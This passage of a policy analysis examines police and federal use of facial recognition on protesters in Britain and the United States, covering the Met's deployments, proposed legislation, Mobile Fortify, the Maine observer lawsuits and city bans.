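Supporters of the present arrangement can point to changes since 2020. South Wales Police once had a category that could have put any activist on a watchlist, and a court declared the rules behind it unlawful. The Met now publishes rules on who can be on a watchlist and where its cameras can go, and anyone can check a deployment against them. Courts can also enforce a published police policy, so if officers scanned a march for people outside the permitted categories, a marcher could ask a judge to rule that they had acted unlawfully. These supporters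 think judges should insist on clear rules but leave their content to the police and Parliament, which can be held to account for it.

Critics answer that the police wrote these rules and can change them. Within four months of being sued, the Met replaced its whole policy to tighten the wording. It could loosen the policy just as quickly, provided the new version was still clear. The officer who decides whether scanning a protest is proportionate belongs to the force that wants to do it, and the body that oversees the system answers to that force's management. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that European Union case law requiring a court or an independent body to approve some kinds of surveillance in advance did not apply. So nobody outside the force has to approve a scan. The Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law against the police, and people can sue, but neither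 has to happen before the police put up cameras.

The critics have the stronger argument on protests. The rules on watchlists and locations do limit police, and a court compelled police to write rules of that kind. For protests, the Met only requires an officer to consider the risk of deterring people, and the officer can still go ahead. No British court has yet stopped police from scanning a demonstration, ordered them to delete a match from one, or decided what would justify scanning one.

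Neither ruling prevents a marcher from challenging a single deployment as a disproportionate interference with her right to assemble. Proving deterrence might be easier than it has been in American courts, because the Met has acknowledged in its policy that scanning a protest may deter people. But the march would be over by the time she brought the case, and she would normally have no more than three months to file a claim for judicial review.

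## How far do British police hold back at protests?

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition ten years ago and have used it operationally since 2020, as Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, recounts in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. Until May 2026 the force did not use the cameras at London gatherings it classed as demonstrations. No judge or regulator had required this, but senior officers worried that the cameras might put people off protesting. They began using them at demonstrations once they had intelligence of a threat to public safety.

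### Protests and "events"

South Wales Police showed no such caution in 2018, when they scanned people arriving at the Cardiff arms fair while Ed Bridges protested outside.

King Charles's coronation in London in May 2023 raised the same issue. The Met said its watchlist would focus on people whose presence would raise public protection concerns, such as those wanted by the courts, and that it did not use the technology to identify people because of their links to protest. Pete Fussey, who had led an independent review of the force's early trials, said the deployment would be Britain's largest yet. Republicans planned to demonstrate along the route, and Silkie Carlo stayed away because of the cameras.

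The Metropolitan Police did not count the coronation as a protest, so Sir Mark Rowley could say in September 2025 that the force had never used live scanning at one. He was explaining why it had not used facial recognition at Unite the Kingdom, a march led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Rowley was "cautious on using it on protests as opposed to events" because of freedom of speech, according to Briefly's *Met chief reveals why facial recognition was not used*. Police made 22 arrests at the march, according to a Metropolitan Police reply to an information request. Jaffer reported that the force had scanned crowds at the Notting Hill Carnival only weeks before the march and that it denied having a double standard.

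That distinction leaves a gap, because a republican holding a placard at a coronation is protesting as much as anyone on a march. The distinction also exposed the Met to a charge of unfairness, since it had scanned a festival of London's Caribbean community but not a far-right rally. Campaigners wanted fewer cameras, but police can also answer that charge by scanning such rallies too. Eight months later the Met did so, although it gave a different reason.

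### The cameras at Euston and King's Cross

Unite the Kingdom returned on 16 May 2026, the day of the FA Cup Final and of a pro-Palestinian march through central London. At a briefing three days earlier, Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman promised the "most assertive possible use of our powers", according to the Metropolitan Police's transcript, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. Police Professional reported Harman as saying that Jewish and Muslim Londoners had felt intimidated by earlier protests, and that some had avoided central London or hidden signs of their faith. This is a serious argument for firm policing, because crowds, like cameras, can frighten people away from public places.

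The Met announced that it would use facial recognition cameras in the borough of Camden, which Newsday noted was not on the march's route. Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) places them at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras, stations where marchers were likely to arrive. Police said they were looking for people who might endanger public safety in connection with the event. They included people still wanted after violence at the 2025 rally, according to Particle's *London Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, a news summary. The force said it would delete everyone else's biometric data within seconds.

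About 60,000 people joined Robinson's march. Facial recognition led to three arrests, all of people wanted for failing to appear in court, and the Met said none of them had any link to either protest, according to Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*. Officers also caught two men as they arrived for the march, on suspicion of causing serious injury in Birmingham, where a car had run a man over. LADbible quoted the Met as saying the pair "were spotted". The cameras were meant to find people like them, but all three facial recognition arrests were for missed court dates, so officers apparently found the pair some other way.

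The Met could reply that announcing the cameras kept violent people at home. That may be true, but it is as hard to prove as the claim that cameras deter peaceful marchers. If the announcement did keep violent people away, it may well have kept some peaceful marchers away too.

Avoiding a scan may soon be harder. The Met plans fixed cameras for the West End and Soho, and officers will be able to move them as crime patterns change, according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. When a march comes through, the force will have to decide whether to switch off cameras that are already running, which is a harder decision than not sending out a camera van.

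### Who could have stopped the cameras?

Before the May march, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who reviews police use of these technologies, warned that misidentifications and breaches of rights could lead to court cases against the Met, according to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*. The Met went ahead with the deployment. The commissioner can advise and criticise but cannot forbid a deployment.

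The Information Commissioner's Office has enforcement powers, but so far it has mostly relied on audits. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it made 107 recommendations to five police forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The recommendations cover areas such as accuracy, bias and how long forces keep data. Forces that follow them should make fewer mistakes at a march, but they could still scan the crowd.

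One force, Essex Police, paused live scanning before the regulator's audit after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause began in or before March 2026. A press photograph taken by 10 May, which accompanies Ball (2026), *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, shows an Essex Police scanning operation in Brentwood. The pause shows that evidence of bias can lead a force to stop scanning, at least until it is satisfied with the fix. It was unrelated to protest, and a more accurate system would remove the reason for it.

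Ethics panels have even less power. The London Policing Ethics Panel said in 2019 that the Met should use live facial recognition only where each deployment was necessary and proportionate, but the panel cannot veto an operation.

Police have also kept using the cameras after public criticism. Despite the campaigners' letter about the Notting Hill Carnival, the Met scanned the crowds there in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 Liberty, Big Brother Watch and six other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt their planned roll-out, as Collings (2026) describes in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*. The groups objected that live scanning treats every passer-by as a suspect.

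The clearest case of restraint is therefore the Met's decision in September 2025 to keep cameras away from a large and partly violent march, where it had an obvious reason to want them. But Rowley made that decision under a policy that tells officers to weigh the risk of deterring protesters. The force apparently applied the same policy when it decided the other way in May, so the policy's wording did not settle either decision.

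### Searches after the march

Live scanning at least leaves a public record, because the Met publishes a log of its deployments with the number of arrests and their outcomes. When the Met replied about the 2025 rally, the log did not give the type of crime, so a reader could not tell whether someone arrested near a march was wanted for burglary or for blocking a road.

Britain has little more than totals for retrospective searches, and these do not show how many of the faces came from demonstrations. Even the best-known result is uncertain. Police chiefs said they had identified 127 suspects after the 2024 riots, but according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*, the policing minister gave the figure as 127 arrests, and not every identification leads to an arrest.

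The law requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The Metropolitan Police have written one that covers retrospective searching in general, but nobody has to publish one for a particular march.

Officers can also combine the two methods by taking a suspect's face from recordings of one rally and putting it on the live watchlist for the next, even if they do not know the person's name. If the reports about the May watchlist are right, the Met may have done this with people wanted after the 2025 violence. Looking for someone filmed attacking an officer seems reasonable. The Met's own rules on who may go on a watchlist stop officers from doing the same with a peaceful speaker.

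### The law the government has promised

Ministers consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. They wanted it to allow the use of facial recognition "at significantly greater scale", according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). The Home Office accepted in its *Options assessment* (2025) that the technology could interfere with peaceful assembly.

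The government responded on 4 November 2026 with a Home Office news release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, in which ministers promised an independent watchdog, a statutory code of practice and compulsory testing for bias. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. An £11 million investment will triple the number of scanning vans. The release does not mention protest.

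The most relevant promise is that police will have to act proportionately and on intelligence, scanning only where they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That is a weak limit on scanning a march, because a crowd of tens of thousands will nearly always include somebody who has missed a court date, as the three arrests in May showed. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal suggested a stricter test of reasonable grounds to think that the people on the watchlist *will* be there. The proportionality requirement could limit scanning more, but the Met already applies a proportionality test.

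William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said much was missing. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he lists peaceful assembly among the rights that live scanning conflicts with, and asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality. He also asks which safeguards will go in the act and which in the code. This matters to protesters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an act. The rules are due in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament by 17 November.

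An injunction could also stop a force that repeatedly broke the rules, but a march lasts only an afternoon, so it would come too late for anyone who had already walked past the cameras. Requiring somebody outside the force to approve each protest deployment in advance would address that problem, but ministers have not announced any such requirement.

Police base their case for wider use on arrests. Live scanning has helped the Met arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, some suspected of violent or sexual offences, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Those arrests are a benefit, but the Met counts three arrests from its only declared protest deployment.

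Liberty (2026) welcomed the promise of a law, for which it had long campaigned, but said the safeguards should have existed before the cameras reached the high street. Big Brother Watch goes further and wants police to stop new deployments until Parliament has legislated. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the High Court ruling had left campaigners in "a precarious place", because the judges left the wider objections to others and nobody else was ready to hear them.

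### Covering one's face

Marchers can wear masks to avoid a scan, but police can often make them take the masks off. Under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, an officer of inspector rank or above can authorise police in a particular area to order people to remove anything worn mainly to hide their identity. Refusing is an offence. At the pro-Palestinian march in May 2026, LADbible reported, police arrested a woman who appeared to have refused to take off her mask. They were probably using this power.

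The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a broader offence. Police would designate an area where they expected a protest to involve crime, and anyone who concealed their identity there would commit an offence, even if no officer had asked them to uncover. The bill allowed defences for health, religion and work. It is unclear whether the offence is in force.

Under the 1994 act a marcher may keep her mask on until an officer tells her to remove it, so she can walk past a camera unrecognised. The new offence would make it illegal for her to put the mask on. Wanting to avoid facial recognition is not one of the defences, so an exile who fears for relatives abroad would have to rely on the goodwill of individual officers.

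### Searching from an officer's phone

In November 2026, the Met announced a six-month trial of operator-initiated facial recognition that lets 100 officers photograph suspects without consent and search about one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which summarises a report in The Independent. The trial uses NeoFace, the same product the force uses for live scanning, according to Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises more facial recognition concerns*.

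General laws such as the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law apply to these phone searches, and the Met has promised to delete the data when nothing matches. But the rules the High Court approved in April, on locations, watchlists and the risk of deterring protesters, concern live scanning. A phone search has no watchlist to restrict, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes the phone tool as one for officers who decide they need to take someone's picture. Unless the trial has its own rule about demonstrations, the officer at the scene decides whether to scan a protester.

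The size of the database also increases the chance of error. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test, NeoFace wrongly flagged 0.30% of passes by people who were not on a list of 178,000 faces. If errors rise in proportion to the list, a million faces would give

0.30% × 1,000,000 / 178,000 ≈ 1.7%,

or about one wrong result for every 60 people searched who are not in the database. This is only a rough guide, because the test used an older version at a threshold of 0.6 and video of people walking, and a close-up photograph should produce better results. An officer can also compare the result with the person in front of them. Shaun Thompson's case suggests that this does not always end the matter quickly.

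Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch (2026) said the tool could turn people into "walking ID cards", since people generally do not have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law. The group found that Black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of scans with the same kind of tool in South Wales but only 7% of the population, so officers scanned them about four times as often per head as everyone else. The comparison is imperfect because the people officers meet on a city street at night differ from the resident population, but the force needs to explain a gap that large.

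Police have a reasonable case for scanning people they suspect of an offence. They can already arrest a suspect whose name they cannot otherwise establish, so a scan may spare some people a trip to the police station. That argument does not apply to marchers who are not suspected of anything, and whether the trial protects them depends on how strictly the Met limits scans to suspects. Protesters can easily come under suspicion. In May the Met set conditions on the routes and timings of both marches, and breaking such a condition is an offence, so a marcher who strays down the wrong street could become a suspect.

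## How have American police and federal agents used it on protesters?

In April 2015, protests broke out in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. Some of the protests turned into riots. Geofeedia, which sold police a tool for monitoring social media by location, later boasted in a marketing document that officers had run people's posted photos through facial recognition software, found some with outstanding warrants and arrested them directly from the crowd. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published the document in 2016.

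This account comes from Geofeedia, which was selling a product, so it may be exaggerated. The company called the people arrested rioters, but the software could show only that someone had a warrant, not that they had done anything wrong at the protest.

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, racial justice protests spread across the country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Six said they had used facial recognition on images from that summer's protests and unrest: the FBI, the Marshals Service, the Park Police, the Capitol Police, the Postal Inspection Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. All six said they had been looking for people suspected of crimes. Postal inspectors, for example, used Clearview AI, which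 searches billions of pictures copied from the internet, to look for people suspected of stealing mail or damaging post office property.

The GAO's June 2021 report relies on what agencies told its auditors. Thirteen of the 14 agencies that used systems belonging to states, cities or companies did not track which ones their employees were using. One agency first told the auditors that its staff did not use such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The report's count of six agencies therefore includes only those that knew about their use and disclosed it.

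### Derrick Ingram and the New York records

On 7 August 2020, dozens of New York police officers, with dogs and a helicopter, surrounded the Manhattan apartment building of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. They accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into her ear through a megaphone at a protest in June. Ingram refused to come out without seeing a warrant and broadcast the standoff on Instagram. The police left after several hours, and he turned himself in the next day.

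Journalists at the scene noticed an officer holding a lead report from the department's facial identification section, with a picture that appeared to come from Ingram's Instagram account. The police then confirmed that they had used facial recognition. Without that report, Ingram might never have learned how they found him. The police had said publicly that they did not use the technology to identify people at political rallies. That policy gives an organiser little protection if the police treat a shout through a megaphone as an assault, because they can then say they were looking for the suspect in an alleged assault rather than monitoring a rally.

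A month later Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, asked the police for records of how they had used facial recognition and other surveillance on that year's protests. The police refused, arguing that they would have to go through some 30 million documents. The groups sued in July 2021. A year later a New York judge ruled that the police had broken the state's public records law and ordered them to hand over about 2,700 documents and emails from March to September 2020.

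Amnesty had to show only that the police held the records and had no valid reason to withhold them, not that the police had frightened or punished anyone. It still took almost two years to get the order, and a records order cannot stop a search or delete a match.

### Mobile Fortify

The largest American programme is federal, so some cities' bans on police use of facial recognition do not apply to it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which carry out most immigration arrests. In mid-2025 both agencies began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face or takes their fingerprints, and the app immediately searches government databases for a match. The face search is operator-initiated facial recognition, which the Met began trying in November 2026.

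The app searches about 200 million images, according to a complaint cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) cites federal records for its figure of more than 1.2 billion stored face images. The figures may differ because the app searches only part of what the department stores. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that the databases include one that CBP built to check travellers' faces at borders and airports, the Border Patrol's enforcement records, and a general DHS store of immigration histories and past encounters. Many American citizens are in the first because they have flown abroad.

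A database of that size requires an extremely strict threshold. A limit of one wrong match in five billion pairs of strangers kept errors low for 12 million mugshots, and the equivalent limit for 200 million images would be about one in 80 billion. DHS may well have set such a threshold, but a person who has just been scanned cannot check.

According to an internal DHS privacy assessment, people cannot opt out, and the department keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are US citizens. The news site 404 Media obtained the document, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) summarised it in a letter of protest to the department. The photographs and the places where agents took them go into the Automated Targeting System, which CBP uses to assess travellers. A picture of a demonstrator taken in January 2026 would therefore stay there until January 2041, whereas the Met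 has promised to delete unmatched phone scans at once.

According to Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere*, once the app has produced a name, an agent can run a "Super Query" that brings up vehicles, addresses and travel records linked to that person. Castillo also reports that the department told critics that "formal privacy oversight" governs the app and that access, use and retention are strictly limited. The retention limit is fifteen years, which would not reassure many marchers.

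DHS had tighter rules under a 2023 directive, which required tests for bias and gave the department's privacy and civil rights offices a role in overseeing facial recognition. The department rescinded it by 14 February 2025, a few months before the app appeared. The directive would not have let protesters refuse a scan, though, because its right to opt out covered only uses outside law enforcement.

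By January 2026 agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by the state of Illinois and the city of Chicago. That would be about 450 times a day. The figure covers everyone scanned, with no breakdown of how many were protesters. ICE has since sought to give its facial recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

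### Illinois and Chicago go to court

Illinois and Chicago filed their complaint on 12 January 2026, after a surge of immigration agents into the city. They describe several scans of people who said they were citizens. In one, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who had no ID on him, put him in an unmarked car and scanned his face before letting him go. In another, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school in Aurora. One boy said he was a citizen but had no ID, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

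None of these people was protesting. The complaint also describes agents filming protesters, journalists and bystanders with phones, body cameras and vehicle cameras, but Illinois does not claim that every recording was biometric. The state argues that people cannot tell whether an agent pointing a phone at them is filming them, scanning them or adding them to an intelligence file. That uncertainty could deter people even where no agent ran a search, and the state says residents have stayed away from protests, schools, clinics and courts.

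Illinois argues that Congress allowed agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after they had begun proceedings to deport someone, but that agents now scan people first and look for a legal basis afterwards. It also relies on the privacy clause in its constitution and on its biometrics law. None of these claims depends on anyone's motive, so protesters would not have to prove that an agent meant to punish them. The argument about Congress is the strongest, since states generally cannot regulate how federal officers do federal work. If it succeeded, it would protect protesters along with everybody else.

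It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any of the claims about Mobile Fortify, so the scans that Illinois describes remain allegations.

### Observers in Minnesota

In Minnesota, another surge drew large protests and observers, residents who follow immigration agents and film them making arrests. Agents shot and killed two American citizens there, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and officials called both domestic terrorists.

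The ACLU represents Mubashir Khalif Hussen, a 20-year-old Somali American citizen. Its lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler said in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026) that agents seized Hussen, refused to look at his passport card, drove him to a federal building and insisted on scanning his face. Hussen was not at a protest either. Asked about protesters, Wessler said that agents were filming and harassing them but "we don't know the degree" to which they were using facial recognition. Bloomberg does report that agents have pulled images from the databases while detaining American protesters.

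The clearest claim of a scan followed by a penalty comes from a Minnesota observer. She said DHS cancelled her membership of Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through passport control, days after an agent identified her with facial recognition, according to Law&Crime's *Kristi Noem, DHS violated 1st Amendment by using facial recognition software*. The department gave no reason. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the scan led to the cancellation.

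NPR reported that other observers there said agents they were following by car had led them to the observers' own homes, to show that the agents knew where they lived. Agents did not need facial recognition to do this, because another app on their phones, Mobile Companion, reads licence plates and brings up the owner's address, the car's movements and information from private data brokers. Someone whom an agent greets by name can seldom tell whether the agent identified her by her face or her car, and a rule that restricted only facial recognition would still let agents identify people by their licence plates.

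### "A nice little database"

On 20 January 2026 DHS announced an operation in Maine called "Catch of the Day". The next morning Elinor Hilton, a Portland resident, drove to a hardware store car park in South Portland and began filming an arrest. According to the complaint, several agents pointed phones at her, one of them from about six inches away. One agent told her that if she kept coming she would go on a "domestic terrorist watchlist" and that agents would come to her house that night.

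Two days later Colleen Fagan, a social worker, was filming agents outside an apartment building. One agent appeared to film her face and another her licence plate. In an exchange she recorded, she asked why they were taking down her information. The second agent said, "Cause we have a nice little database," and told her that she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

The two women sued DHS and several of its agencies and officials on 23 February, represented by lawyers from the nonprofit Protect Democracy and others. They want to represent everyone in Maine whose data agents collect because that person peacefully observed or recorded immigration operations. They claim that agents retaliated against them for exercising their rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, and that agents burdened their speech. They make each claim twice, once over the collection and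 keeping of data and once over the threats.

DHS told NPR that it had no database of domestic terrorists, but that it did monitor and investigate threats, assaults and obstruction (*A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*, 2026). Reuters had reported that month that two ICE officials confirmed an internal system holding protesters' names, photographs, licence plates and locations, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters*. Both statements could be true if the system has another name and DHS counts following its agents as obstruction.

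In court the government called the agents' words "empty threats" that broke DHS policy. It said it had reminded agents in Maine of the rules and that a search of ICE databases had found no entry for either woman. The policy forbids agents to target people for exercising First Amendment rights or to keep records of how citizens exercise them. One exception covers records pertinent to authorised law enforcement activity, and an agent who thinks observers get in the way could use it to justify most records of them.

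### The March ruling

Judge John Woodcock refused to grant the women an emergency order on 23 March 2026 because they could not yet prove all they needed to. For that ruling, he accepted their account of their encounters and said the videos confirmed it. He also restated the public's well-established right to film officers at work.

They had no evidence that the database existed or that they were in it, and they could not show that anyone above the agents had approved the threats. Woodcock contrasted their two statements with a Los Angeles case in which nearly 50 journalists, observers and protesters had described a pattern of violence by federal agents. He reasoned that training and discipline might be enough if a few agents had broken the rules, but that an official policy of suppressing speech would call for much more from a court. He noticed that the government was careful not to deny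 having a database on protesters, and had said only that these two were not in one.

Their lawyers also conceded that they did not know whether the agents had run the women's pictures through Mobile Fortify, or even whether the phones belonged to the government. The leading American lawsuit over facial recognition and dissent therefore began without proof that anyone had used the technology. The government admitted only that some of the images were still on the agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit required it to preserve them.

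A person who asks a federal court to restrain officials in the future must show a real and immediate threat that they will harm her again. The rule comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom police had choked, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. Woodcock found that a past threat, which ICE had since disowned, did not meet that standard. The women said they had stopped observing, but their lawyers had not put evidence of this into the record, so the judge could not weigh the chilling effect they described.

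The judge also thought the order the two women wanted was too vague. It would have barred agents from collecting the women's data because of their protected activity, but agents would have had to recognise the women to know whose data to leave alone, and their lawyers had not explained how that could work. In Minnesota, an appeals court had already suspended an order that stopped agents from retaliating against peaceful protesters, on the ground that it protected everybody and not just the people who had sued.

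### The agents' own records

Woodcock allowed both sides to gather evidence quickly. In April Polyxenia Pantos and Carlyn Williams, a married couple from South Portland, joined the case. Pantos had observed agents on 20 January while driving Williams's car. That afternoon someone from DHS called Williams and warned her about a domestic terrorism watchlist, and border officers later detained both women as they returned from Canada, according to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

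People who sue the government for recording their political activity may have to give it more names when the two sides exchange evidence. In *Hilton v. Noem*, the government demanded documents that the observers wanted to withhold or redact to protect their associates, and its court filings included a list of participants in a chat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. A magistrate judge allowed three other people to give statements under pseudonyms and issued a series of orders on what each side had to hand over.

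On 2 October the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until trial. They said that their evidence now disproved what the government had told the judge in March. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), they make these claims, which are one side's reading of documents that the public can see only in part:

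- The agent who rang Williams had created a record on her in an investigative database, and that record led to the detentions at the border.
- The same agent tried and failed to create a record on Hilton, but made records on other observers at the car park because they were "professional protestors".
- When one team reported that it had observers with it, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home."
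- The department's own witness testified that agents may lead observers to their homes, and that threatening someone with a terrorist label could be an appropriate technique.

If the second claim is right, the government's March statement that Hilton was not in a database was accurate but misleading, because people who had stood near her were in one. Her own record was missing only because the agent had failed to create it. The plaintiffs had been able to look into agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine.

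These records are also the best evidence so far that a file on an observer can have consequences. According to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, they show how information that ICE enters about a person can reach CBP's border screening. The information seems to have come from a licence plate reader or simply an agent's notes. The couple's complaint alleged only that agents had recorded, at a minimum, Williams's licence plate number.

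### When a photograph is not enough

A plaintiff who alleges retaliation usually has to prove that the First Amendment protected her activity, that officials then took action against her that would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that they did so because of the protected activity. Filming an arrest from a lawful distance meets the first requirement. The other two are hard to prove if an agent only pointed a phone at her.

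Agents can generally photograph people in public, and they sometimes have good reason to, such as recording someone who is blocking a car or protecting themselves against a false complaint. A court may therefore decide that a photograph alone would not deter an ordinary person. Motive is even harder to prove, because an agent who films to intimidate looks the same as one who films to gather evidence. Fagan and Hilton had an unusually good case because the agents stated their reasons on camera. If the agents had scanned both women in silence and walked away, the women could not have shown why, and they might not have known they had anything to complain about.

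The plaintiffs in Maine respond that collecting someone's biometric data because she observed the police is itself the violation, whether or not the data ends up in a database or anyone threatens her. This argument has considerable merit. Unlike an ordinary snapshot, a face scan can come with a name, an address and a place in a border-screening system for 15 years, and a reasonable person might well stay at home to avoid that. But the argument still depends on why the agent collected the data. Woodcock did not decide the point in March.

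Williams and Pantos are in a better position than Hilton and Fagan were, because border officers detained them. They have told the court that they no longer observe at all. Hilton now has evidence that the treatment may recur, which the judge found missing the first time. The plaintiffs say that in June 2026 an agent led her to the address on her driving licence and stopped conspicuously in front of the house.

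Other plaintiffs are now trying to prove that there is a national policy. EPIC and three legal observers sued DHS in July 2026 over what they call a secret policy of collecting personal information about protected activity, according to EPIC. Common Cause, a democracy advocacy group, followed in September with accounts from seven of its members, according to NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026). More witnesses should help answer the objection that two statements do not make a pattern, but they don't guarantee a win. The same month, a federal judge dismissed an ACLU of Minnesota case that concerned agents' use of force against protesters and observers rather than face scans, according to O'Neal's *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* (2026).

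Some groups have instead requested records, as Amnesty did. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a federal records request about how often agents use the app and what rules govern it. The answers could provide the evidence of policy that individual protesters lack.

In Maine the government has asked Woodcock to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs filed their last arguments for an injunction on 16 October. As of late November, their lawyers' list of filings, Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), showed no ruling on either request. By then the plaintiffs had narrowed their demands. They want the judge to neutralise the record on Williams, stop officials from penalising the four of them using data collected because they were observing, and ban agents from threatening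 them with watchlists or leading them to their homes. They also want agents in Maine to receive a copy of the decision. Even if the judge granted all of this, agents could still photograph observers' faces and search for matches.

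## Which American limits have worked?

Maine has had one of the strictest American laws on facial recognition since 2021, but it binds only state and local officials. It gave no protection from federal agents to Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, who filmed immigration agents there. City bans do not bind federal agents either. Rules for city and state police have a mixed record. In Detroit, searches have fallen to a handful a year under an agreement that a federal court can enforce. Elsewhere, officers got round the rules through searches run by a neighbouring force, a fire marshal or a private camera network.

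### City bans and the force next door

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Others followed, many of them after the killing of George Floyd. Portland, Oregon, passed its ban in September 2020, during months of protest, and extended it to private businesses in places open to the public. The ban did not cover the federal agents sent to the city's protests that summer. MacMillan (2024), in a Washington Post investigation, cited a trade group's count of 21 cities or counties with bans, plus Vermont.

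He also found that police in two of the largest of those cities had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco officers made at least five such requests after the ban, none of which returned a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance and that the department had not authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences. The police have since admitted six breaches, and a non-profit group has sued over them, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. It is unclear how the suit ended.

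Austin's 2020 council resolution barred city employees from using facial recognition, or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approved an exception for imminent danger. Police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview AI account, still gave Austin police the results of at least 13 searches. Austin officers had explicitly asked for searches at least six times. In at least seven other cases, it is not clear that they had asked. One detective wrote to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches, saying the robbery unit had referred him. Austin's police department said nobody had authorised this and began a review.

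The bans probably prevented many searches. San Francisco's police admit to six breaches over several years, whereas Detroit, a smaller city without a ban, logged 115 requests in 2020 alone. But a count of requests leaves out searches that nobody formally requested. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police circulated fliers with suspects' pictures to other agencies, which might run a face search and send back a name. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In 2020, however, a regional intelligence centre had sent them a face match in a gun case, which they said they had not asked for. The centre's director said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit.

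San Francisco's known breaches concerned robberies, stabbings and an assault, so they don't show what the police would do after a march. An officer who wanted to identify someone in a crowd could use the same route. Breaches are also hard to discover. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. In most places, prosecutors do not have to tell defendants that it was used.

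A ban also does little for people the police have already identified. Milwaukee's police have stopped using facial recognition, but cases that relied on it are still in the courts, according to *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026).

### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. Before passing the ban, the council cut a wider system of approvals and regular reports from the proposal, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating such crimes (Police Magazine, 2022).

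That same year a non-profit called Project NOLA added live facial recognition to its cameras in the city. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs the network, which collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of them can recognise faces. These cameras compare passers-by with "hot lists" of about 250 people, and on a busy day they produce hundreds of alerts, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Project NOLA sent the alerts straight to police officers. Agaro (2025), writing for EPIC, called this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed only searches in specific cases.

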